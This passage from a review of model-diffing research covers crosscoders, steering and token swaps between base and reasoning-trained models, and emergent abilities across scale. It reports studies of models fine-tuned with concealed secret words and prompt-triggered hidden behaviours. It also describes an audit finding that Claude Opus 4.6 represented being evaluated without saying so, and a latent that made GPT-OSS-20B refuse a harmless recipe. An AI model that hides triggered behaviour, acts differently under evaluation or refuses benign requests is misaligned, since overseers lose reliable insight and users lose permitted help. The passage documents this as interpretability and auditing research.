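delta loss = squared norm of [(fine-tuned activation − base activation) − (difference predicted by the non-shared latents)]

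The shared latents cannot contribute to this prediction. The researchers also have each model answer general prompts, then run both models on both sets of answers. This exposes differences that ordinary text might not.

They tested the method on ten models with deliberately induced behaviours. Six had learned to give harmful advice after training on bad financial, medical or sporting advice, and two had learned false facts. One concealed a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms, steered with them, and examined the texts that activated them most.

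Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten models, while the version with designated shared latents found one in six of the ten. The paper lists five successes for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder but later counts four. The other methods' failures are misses, although Kassem and colleagues describe them as false positives. Their comparison of two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B is a better check for false positives. Every non-shared latent in that comparison had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect.

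The ten successes vary in strength. Steering towards a false belief about baking made the model talk about oven temperatures in reply to unrelated questions. Steering with the latent for the cat preference had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. In the base models, that latent encouraged affection for animals in general.

Adding the harmful-advice direction to a base model made it give harmful advice too, so the base model could already act on the direction. Fine-tuning may have made an existing direction active by default rather than created a new one. The latent can therefore explain a difference in behaviour even if the base model already has the mechanism.

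### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder has separate encoder weights and directions for each model, so the two activation vectors don't need to have the same length or come from related networks. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use a crosscoder across architectures, comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. The paired models split text into tokens differently, so they first had to match activations over corresponding stretches of text.

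To check that the shared part of the dictionary was meaningful, they took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, expressed it using shared latents, and rebuilt it from Qwen's directions for those latents. Steering Qwen with the rebuilt direction produced behaviour very similar to Llama's.

The exclusive part contained some clear differences. One Qwen latent controlled agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. The unmodified model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It answered with propaganda when the latent was strengthened and more truthfully when it was weakened. A Llama latent controlled claims of American superiority. GPT-OSS-20B had a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not expected. Strengthening this latent made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

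To test exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then steered both models and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. The political and copyright latents all received the maximum exclusivity score, meaning the translated directions could not reproduce their effects in the other model.

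These were selected cases, however. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most latents in the exclusive sections do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend the method as a first screen. The Llama latent appeared in only two of three training runs with different random starts. An exclusive latent also doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Llama can represent the Communist Party's positions, but it has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

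Most of these findings concern what a model tends to do rather than how well it can do something, a distinction that matters for attribution. For example, suppressing the copyright latent made GPT-OSS-20B attempt to recite protected works, but in most cases the model invented the text. The latent therefore explains the refusals but not any gap in accurate recitation.

### Auditing an explanation of a higher score

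*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to explain a ratings gap between Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's instruction-tuned model, and a version of it trained further with SimPO. SimPO teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. On LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, the SimPO version was rated 1260 and the original 1241, after a correction for style. On the standard Elo scale, a 19-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of direct comparisons.

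They first trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents directly on the two models. None of the latents was exclusive to either model by the usual thresholds, and most relative norms lay between 0.3 and 0.6.

The researchers suggest that SimPO mainly adjusts existing behaviour, and other evidence is consistent with that. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three smaller models. SimPO largely preserved the parent model's representations, while another method, DPO, rotated shared directions. But a crosscoder's failure to find exclusive latents is weak evidence that little has changed, because an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder missed at least half of the induced behaviours in Kassem and colleagues' tests.

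Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model with their shared pretrained base, Gemma-2-9b. After latent scaling, 113 latents were specific to the parent and 92 to the SimPO version. A language model labelled these latents based on the texts that activated them, and the researchers compared each category's share of the total. From these shares they report, for example, a 151.7% increase in instruction following and a 68.5% decrease in hallucination detection.

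The paper reports only percentages, so the counts below are reconstructed from them. Every percentage matches a whole number of latents if the totals are 112 for the parent and 89 for the SimPO version. The original totals were 113 and 92, so a few latents may have gone unlabelled.

| Category | Parent (of 112) | SimPO version (of 89) | Printed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
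| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

On this reading, most of the reported increase in safety comes from the smaller total. A category with the same number of latents in both models would show a 26% increase, because 112/89 is 1.26. One extra safety latent brings that to 32.8%. Information processing also shows an increase, although the SimPO version has three fewer latents in that category.

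The largest changes are also based on very few latents. If the five hallucination latents were split between the two models at random, in proportion to each model's total, the parent would get at least four of them about a quarter of the time. The SimPO version would get at least four of the six instruction-following latents about as often.

Also, each set of latents comes from a different crosscoder. Even two crosscoders trained on the same pair of models might differ by two or three latents per category if they had different random starts. The researchers did not report this comparison, so we don't know how much variation random starts cause.

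The ratings don't follow the latent counts closely either. Instruction following gained 14 points, less than the overall 19, although its latents show the largest increase. The paper says technical capabilities fell by 17.4% and that the ratings reflect this, but coding and maths each gained 11 points, so the ratings show at most a smaller gain. The 17.4% fall is also for a broad class that contains code, creative writing, role-play and descriptions of the model itself, but has no category for maths. Creative writing gained 28 points, although it belongs to this class.

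The number of latents is a poor measure of ability. A model might represent a skill with one strong latent or several weak ones, and a latent for detecting hallucinations might have no effect on how often the model hallucinates. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot definitively establish that the differences in latents cause the differences in performance, though elsewhere they write that SimPO's gains "stem from specific capability shifts".

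To support that claim, they would have to intervene on the model. For example, they could add the SimPO version's instruction-following latents to the parent's activations, collect new ratings and calculate how much of the gap this closes. Venhoff and colleagues made a similar calculation after steering base models towards their reasoning-trained versions. As a control, they could add equally strong latents from unrelated categories. Until someone does this, the differences found in the study are only candidate explanations for the 19-point gap.

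### Comparing outputs alone

Researchers can also look for differences without examining either model's internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts and compared them in two ways. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. In the second, a separate "reader" model processes the answers, and a sparse autoencoder applied to the reader's activations is used to find latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

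When the researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, the two methods predicted which model would show a behaviour about equally well. Raters also found their hypotheses about equally interesting. One advantage of the language model's descriptions was that they were less literal. When a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the language model described it as using tables to organise information, while the latent-based method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

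This sets a standard for crosscoders, although it does not test them directly because neither method uses the activations of the models being compared. If a language model can find a difference by reading the models' answers, a crosscoder has to provide more than the same description, such as a direction that changes the behaviour when researchers steer with it.

Reading outputs would be a sensible first step for the SimPO version. Boughorbel and colleagues suspect that formatting and polish explain some of its success with voters, and both are easy to see in the answers. In one of Kempf and colleagues' comparisons, only the language model detected that fine-tuning had cut the average answer from 496 tokens to 68.

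Diffing agents choose their own prompts instead of using a fixed set. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind described an agent that sends prompts to two models, compares up to five answers from each, and decides what to try next. It has at most ten turns. The researchers instructed it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ, and ran it 50 times for each pair of models.

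Some of the agent's findings concern style, such as Gemini 3 Flash's tendency to name the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne". Another concerns capability. When asked for text of an exact length, such as 37 words, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded every time in the agent's tests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed and resorted to disjointed fragments. The agent described this gap precisely and identified the conditions under which it appears, but its method doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it.

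The agent rarely reported a difference between identical models. When the researchers gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, the agent was better at finding the altered behaviour than at working out what triggered it. It also usually did better than an agent that could question only the altered model, which supports the idea that comparing the models helps.

### What access to internals adds

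Output-only methods can find a difference only if the prompts bring it out. Kempf and colleagues and Google DeepMind both tested a version of Gemma-2-9b that its developers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither group found the assumption with these methods. Both found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and less detailed answers, which was a real side effect. Kempf and colleagues later checked their data and found that few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption and that the model had never stated it.

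Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, show how much access to a model's weights can help in such a case. They fine-tuned models to bring up a topic such as basketball only when a prompt began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on thousands of models with known topics. When they attached it to a new fine-tuned model and asked what topic the model had trained on, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the truth, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions.

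Most of this advantage came from not needing the code. When the researchers included the code in the 20 questions, reading the answers worked about as well as using the adapter. The adapter's skill was also narrow. An adapter trained to report hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa.

A model's internals can also contain information that it never puts into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate activations into text. They used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention it. Comparing two models' answers would reveal such a difference only if it also changed what they wrote.

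The main advantage of using internals to explain a capability gap is that researchers can intervene on what they find. They can transplant a direction into the weaker model, which they cannot do with a description of the two models' answers. A crosscoder supplies the direction but does not show how the network computes it or what later layers do with it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider it an open question whether the latents reflect real differences in how two models process information or more superficial differences in representation.

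## Comparing a base model with its reasoning-trained version

A crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that training created from an old one that has become active in new contexts. This distinction matters for reasoning models because the main dispute about them is whether their extra training installs mechanisms the base model lacks or teaches the model when to use mechanisms it already has.

Developers mostly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, or by distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning trains the model only on its own outputs, so it seems more likely than distillation to reuse mechanisms the base model already had.

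Earlier work on ordinary fine-tuning also suggested that it reuses existing mechanisms. Prakash and colleagues patched activations from arithmetic-tuned models into Llama-7B and found that patching only the heads that fetch the object from the right box closed the whole entity-tracking gap. However, these heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs also reflect any improvement earlier in it. In 2023, Jain and colleagues studied transformers built to run a known program and similarly found that fine-tuning rarely altered existing capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that changed how the model used them. Neither study involved long written reasoning.

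### Building the difference from parts

Venhoff and colleagues call their method constructive model diffing. They try to rebuild the reasoning model's advantage by adding a few interpretable parts to the base model:

1. They collect the reasoning model's solutions to about 12,000 exam questions and average its activations over each sentence.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these averages with only 5 to 15 latents, so that each latent has to cover a broad type of sentence. A language model names the types from examples, such as "Problem Decomposition" or "Performing Calculations".
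3. They run the base model on the reasoning model's solutions and find the tokens where its first choice would have been different. They label each of these tokens with the latent that is most active in the reasoning model.
4. For each label, they train one steering vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. A small network sets the strength of the push. The base model's weights don't change.
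5. The base model then solves new problems while the reasoning model processes the same text. The reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add.

The score of this hybrid gives the share of the gap recovered. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. Without steering, it answered incorrectly. With steering on about 12% of tokens, it first arrived at 1 and wrote that this seemed too low. It then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and gave the correct answer, 17, without proving that this was the maximum.

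The small dictionary's latents vary less between training runs than those of larger dictionaries. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained one autoencoder from five random starts, 93% of its latents matched between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders.

### Nine pairs of models

The version of the paper published at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML covers nine model pairs with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The benchmarks are GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (competition problems) and 1,000 more problems from the collection MATH500 was drawn from.

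| How the reasoning model was trained | Pairs | Average share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 76% |
| Distillation | 4 | 8.5% |
| Both (QwQ-32B) | 1 | about 20% |

The paper reports 11% for distillation, which matches its results only if QwQ-32B counts as distilled. The table's value for QwQ is the one implied by the two averages. The conference abstract counts five models trained by reinforcement learning and four distilled ones, which presumably puts QwQ in the reinforcement learning group. That group's average would then be about 65%. The two groups differ under either classification, but the size of the difference depends on where QwQ is placed.

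Recovery also varied within each group. The two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, recovered only about 49% to 60% on the two harder benchmarks. The larger distilled models recovered 15% to 20%, more than the smaller ones. All four reinforcement learning models come from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all four distilled models learned from the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is therefore between two training recipes that differ in more than whether they use reinforcement learning or imitation.

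An October 2025 preprint reported very different results from the published version. It covered five model pairs and two benchmarks, and its main result was that steering recovered 91% of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH500. At the time, Venhoff and colleagues described QwQ as a product of reinforcement learning. Steering also recovered 57% of the gap to the distilled 32-billion-parameter model on MATH500, compared with 14.8% in the published version.

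Two changes contributed to that drop: the distilled model's score rose from 86.0% to 97.5%, which widened the gap, and the hybrid's score fell from 74.6% to about 66%, judging by the published share. The preprint used a chain-of-thought prompt for the base model and the hybrid, while the published version uses a bare question-and-answer prompt so that any reasoning has to come from the steering. This is a fairer test of the vectors, but it also means that the recovered share depends on how the hybrid is built and prompted as much as on which two models are compared.

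### What the stronger model contributes

The hybrid uses the reasoning model as well as the base model at every token, so some of the recovered gap may come from the reasoning model's ability to detect where a solution needs to change direction.

Besides the vectors for each type of sentence, the preprint's version had a general "bias" vector trained on random stretches of reasoning. In ablations with QwQ on MATH500, the bias vector alone recovered 58% of the gap between the base and reasoning models. This rose to 63% with the other vectors added at random moments, 60% with random vectors added at the right moments, and 91% with the trained vectors added at the right moments. Timing and direction both mattered, but more than half of the gap closed without the right timing or the vectors for specific sentence types. The reasoning model also chose among the candidate tokens that different steering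 strengths produced, so it influenced the wording as well as the timing.

The published version trains only the vectors for the separate types and the network that sets their strength. In its control, random vectors made two base models perform worse than they did with no steering, which shows that steering in an arbitrary direction is not enough.

With 15 vectors and the option of adding none, the reasoning model can pass on at most four bits per token. That is too little to determine the text, though over a thousand tokens it would be more than enough to encode a numerical answer. Nothing suggests that the hybrid does this, and the vectors were trained on other problems. The vectors themselves are a more serious concern, because training them to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens could add information that the base model lacked. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors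 trained at many different layers each recovered a substantial fraction of the gain from full fine-tuning. The change is evidently small in some sense, but it could still include something the base model lacked.

Vectors taken directly from a model's activations, with no optimisation, avoid this problem. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) used such vectors, and its results give the reuse hypothesis mixed support. A direction computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack, that is, abandon a line of work and try another. Neither that direction nor one computed from the reasoning model made the base model backtrack. The two models share a representation, but only the reasoning model uses it to backtrack. Whether that counts as a new mechanism depends partly on the definition, because a computation that determines when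 to backtrack is itself a mechanism, even if everything it triggers was already present in the base model.

### Borrowing single tokens

A simpler experiment replaces some of the base model's tokens with the trained model's, without any steering. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning and tested both models on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They then compared the models' first choices at each token, using the trained model's choice where the two differed and the base model's otherwise. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model.

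| Change to the base model | Correct on one attempt | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same start, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's choice wherever they differ | 18.4% | 91% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | −59% |
| (Trained model) | 19.3% | 100% |

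The third and fourth rows separate the effect of choosing where to intervene from the effect of choosing what to write. The trained model selects the positions in both rows, but using its tokens as well closes another 40% of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also found that the base model's confidence predicts well where the two models will differ most. The base model mainly lacks the right choice of token at those positions, which is evidence against the idea that training teaches only timing.

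Most of the borrowed tokens are also ordinary changes of wording, not recognisable reasoning behaviours. In 38 successful solutions to problems the base model had always failed, such changes made up 75% of the replacements, while opening and pause words such as "Wait" made up about 2%. But these counts don't measure the effect of each kind, and a "Wait" at the right moment may matter more than dozens of paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues suggest but did not run a direct test, which would keep only the reflective replacements at the trained model's chosen positions and compare them with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

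The results are evidence against one simple version of the reuse hypothesis, that reinforcement learning just makes a model more likely to produce solutions it already gave a high probability. Power sampling imitates this by favouring whole solutions that are highly probable under the base model. It recovered 18% to 27% of the gap on MATH-500 in three pairs of models, but brought no consistent gain on AIME.

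*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, swapped tokens between a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and a version trained by reinforcement learning. Using the trained model's choice for an average of 38 tokens per solution raised the base model's score on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model. Putting 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered its score back to 8%. With a more strongly trained version, which scored about 45%, it took 280 tokens to raise the base model to that score and 173 to bring the trained version down to the base model's. Where the models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time.

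These exchanges show that a small number of choices account for the gap, but not that the mechanism making those choices is small or that the base model contains it. A chess player who copied a grandmaster's move at a few critical points in each game would also play far better, without having the grandmaster's ability to find those moves.

### Why distilled models recover so little

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation changes the reasoning mechanisms themselves. The Qwen Pilot Team's measurements are compatible with that conclusion. Supervised fine-tuning, like distillation, trains a model to imitate given text. In Qwen2.5-32B, it changed the model's predictions at far more positions than reinforcement learning did, and these changes occurred throughout the response.

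But a broad change is also harder to rebuild from 15 vectors, whether or not it involves new mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues steered the distilled pairs on 12% to 23% of tokens on MATH500, compared with 5% to 12% for the models trained by reinforcement learning, but steering more often evidently didn't help.

In at least one case, the hybrid's construction looks weak. For the distilled model with 14 billion parameters, restating the problem accounted for 82% of the steering on MATH500 and self-monitoring phrases for 17%, so the hybrid was in effect using two vectors. The training examples also stopped at 2,048 tokens, which would leave out the later parts of long solutions. The preprint's version of the method recovered 58% of the gap for the same pair. The low share recovered in the published version is therefore weak evidence of new mechanisms.

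### Does training widen what a model can solve?

Another way to look for new capabilities is to give both models many attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes good solutions more frequent, the base model should find them too, given enough tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt:

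chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Whether a base model or its trained version scores higher can depend on how many attempts each gets. Suppose the base model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time, while the trained version solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. On a single attempt per problem, the trained version averages 45% and the base model 25.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving the second problem at least once, so it averages 96% and the trained version 50%.

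*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. A distilled model, by contrast, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. This result supports the view that distillation adds something, and it doesn't depend on steering, but it comes from only one model.

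Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Programming tasks are harder to pass by luck, and they showed the same trend. Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the trained model's reasoning paths all exist in the base model, but it has less support. It relies partly on the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions, which they measured on two problems.

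Zhang and colleagues reproduced the crossover but interpret it differently. Their trained model led the base model by 8 to 10 points up to 64 attempts, but both reached about 61% at 256. The base model with borrowed tokens reached 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model and a similar but not significant lead over the base model alone. The trained model's solutions had become much more uniform, with about 3 different openings in 16 attempts compared with nearly 16 for the base model. A trained model can therefore make better choices and still solve no more problems because it explores less, so its pass@k at large k is a poor measure of what it learned.

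Whether training extends what a model can do also seems to depend on the training problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem on which every attempt fails. Those are the problems where a new skill would show. A curriculum with some guidance from a teacher raised pass@256 more consistently, but any new skill may then have come from the teacher.

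*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning widened the range of questions a tool-using agent could solve when one search depended on the result of another. Training the model to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems narrowed that range. Reinforcement learning did not widen the range on pure reasoning problems. The study used a single model with seven billion parameters and 200 training problems, and it attributes the expansion to strategies that the base model already used occasionally.

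Combining known skills is a harder case to classify, because a model that has every skill a problem requires may still lack the mechanism that combines them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems with three to five parts if they had already seen examples of two-part problems. Models that knew the individual skills but had seen no combinations did not improve at all. The paper notes that this conflicts with other researchers' findings that reinforcement learning can teach combination without such examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills improved those skills but carried over unreliably to problems that combined them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes transfer in the other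 direction, from training on combined tasks to the individual skills.

### Judging a base model's latent capabilities

A base model's score on one attempt can greatly understate what it can produce. Qwen3-4B-Base solves about 10% of AIME problems on one attempt and 62% within 256 attempts. When a program can recognise success, as with code that has tests, anyone with the model and enough computing power can generate many attempts and keep one that works. A correct solution among 256 is much less useful when the answers are hard to check.

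Steering and token borrowing provide a different kind of estimate because they need a reasoning model that already exists. A high recovered share means that a small, well-placed change is enough to close most of the gap, but someone with only the base model might not be able to find that change. The fixed rules that Zhang and colleagues tried for inserting reflective words made the model worse, although a single opening word helped. Nobody can train the vectors or copy the reasoning model's choices before that model exists, so these methods are of limited use for forecasting capability jumps after post-training.

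Failure to elicit a capability is even weaker evidence. A model with a 1% success rate, for example, would fail 256 times in a row about one time in thirteen. Even a true success rate of zero applies only to the base model as it stands, since distillation can teach it solutions it would never have found by itself.

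## Comparing small and large models

Developers usually train the small and large models of a family separately, with the same basic design and on the same data. An attention head in the large model is therefore not a later version of a particular head in the small one, whereas a reasoning-trained model inherits its parts from its base model. Some of the most striking gaps between sizes may be partly due to how researchers score the answers, so researchers need to check the shape of the gap before looking for a mechanism.

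### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that small models lack and that appear suddenly as models grow. An ability tested with a few examples in the prompt counts as emergent if models perform at chance level up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates this criterion.

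In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these jumps may be a mirage. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", whereas continuous ones show smooth and predictable change. Suppose a task has an answer ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, then:

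exact-match score = (accuracy per token)^10

Four models of increasing size, each 15 points more accurate per token than the last, would score as follows:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

Nothing in the left-hand column suggests that the largest model acquired a new ability, though a reader who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that it had.

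The choice of metric also changes how much an attribution seems to explain. Suppose an intervention raises the weaker of the last two models from 80% to 87.5% accuracy per token. That recovers half of the gap in per-token accuracy. The exact-match score rises from 10.7% to 26.3%, which recovers only (26.3 − 10.7) / (59.9 − 10.7), or 32%, of the exact-match gap. The share of the gap recovered therefore means little without the metric used to measure it.

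### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They rescored three text-generation tasks with metrics that give credit for partly correct answers, and the jumps remained under every metric. They concluded that exact matching could not fully explain the jumps.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests the objection on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam. It replaces accuracy with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both improve abruptly once a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold. But in the Pythia models, a tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by only about 17%, so an improvement that looks abrupt when plotted against loss could be spread over a wide range of model sizes.

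A continuous metric can also stay flat while parts of an ability improve. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the probability a model assigns to the correct letter stays near a quarter until the model can match answers to letters, however much else it knows. A jump in that probability may therefore come from learning this one step, after the rest of the ability has been improving for some time.

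A language model's average loss can also hide breakthroughs, which Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found by measuring the loss separately for groups of examples (cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, 2026).

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines details such as the starting weights. In small models trained on addition and tested on sums of different lengths, the runs fall into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained when the study scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, instead of by exact match. Evidently, metrics can exaggerate jumps in capability but don't produce all of them.

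If models of the same size can either learn a skill or miss it depending on the training run, part of the difference between one small model and one large one may be luck. Training several models of each size would show whether it is, but this is rarely affordable for large language models.

### Skills in order of frequency

Average loss falls smoothly with size even though some individual abilities seem to arrive abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or a small algorithm. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. The argument then runs as follows:

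1. Some quanta are useful more often than others. Rank them by frequency, and let the frequency of number k follow a power law:

   frequency of quantum k ∝ k^−(α+1)

2. Training acquires the quanta in that order, because the frequent ones reduce the loss most.
3. A model with the first n quanta still pays for all the others. If each missing quantum costs the same amount of loss whenever it is needed, the remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the missing ones, which is approximately:

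   loss − lowest possible loss ∝ n^−α

4. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, so the remaining loss falls as N^−α.

Each quantum arrives in a single step, but there are so many small steps that the overall improvement looks smooth. Performance should jump on a task that depends on one quantum, or on several with similar ranks, and improve gradually on a task that depends on quanta spread widely through the ranking.

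The model also predicts how many more parameters and training examples are needed to learn a rarer skill. With α = 0.4, the skill ranked 1,000th is needed about 25 times less often than the one ranked 100th. Learning it takes ten times as many parameters and, if training data are the limit, about 25 times as many examples. This suggests that a capability could be forecast by estimating how often the skill behind it would help to predict the training text.

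Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. Networks with more neurons or more data solved more subtasks, roughly from the most frequent to the rarest. The loss on each subtask dropped sharply at some scale, while the average loss fell smoothly.

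The problem was built with the assumed structure, so this result shows only that the explanation is possible. The evidence from language is much less clear. On most of the tokens that Michaud and colleagues inspected in the Pythia models, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than just one. They interpret this as several quanta contributing to the same prediction, but a smooth underlying process would look similar. They describe the assumption that everything comes in discrete pieces as probably their riskiest.

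Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, including one of cases where the model continues a numbered sequence. If the theory holds, the sizes of the groups should fall off with a slope of −1.08. They measured a slope of −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 would be compatible with that measurement. Under the theory, a tenfold larger model would have 9% less remaining loss at one end of that range and 64% less at the other. The grouping also used only one model, so it cannot show that a larger model has the same quanta plus some more.

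Later work has found other weaknesses in the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after the fact, that these quanta often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory treats skills as independent when many build on others.

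### The same circuit at different sizes

If larger models mostly add to what smaller ones have, a circuit found in a small model should turn up again in a large one. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits on four simple tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

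They examined one task closely. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary". The circuit has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect the repetition of "John".
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the next heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

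Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step mattered by disrupting the connections between these groups. The steps remained important in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and throughout training once the circuit had formed. The heads performing them sometimes changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after 30 billion, but performance held up because other heads took over. The circuit also differed slightly between model sizes. For example, the 160-million-parameter model did the task without duplicate-token heads.

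Larger models tended to have circuits with more components (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task). Models of most sizes learned the skills at similar points in training. All the models saw the same text, so this fits the theory that frequency in the training text determines the order of learning. But the two largest models tested, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, learned the name task more slowly than the mid-sized ones, which the theory doesn't predict.

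Tigges and colleagues' choice of tasks seriously limits how well their results can explain a capability gap. They chose tasks that small models can learn, and all but the weakest model ended up performing about equally well. Their evidence that models share an algorithm therefore comes from tasks with almost no capability gap. When comparing algorithms, they left out the 70-million-parameter model, the only one that failed the name task, and the two largest models, which would have taken too much computation. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may show different trends.

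### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Chinchilla, a family of Google DeepMind models, shows a real capability gap between small and large models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) scored three sizes on MMLU in two ways, by the letter of the answer and by the probability of its text. Random guessing scores 25%.

| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
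|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
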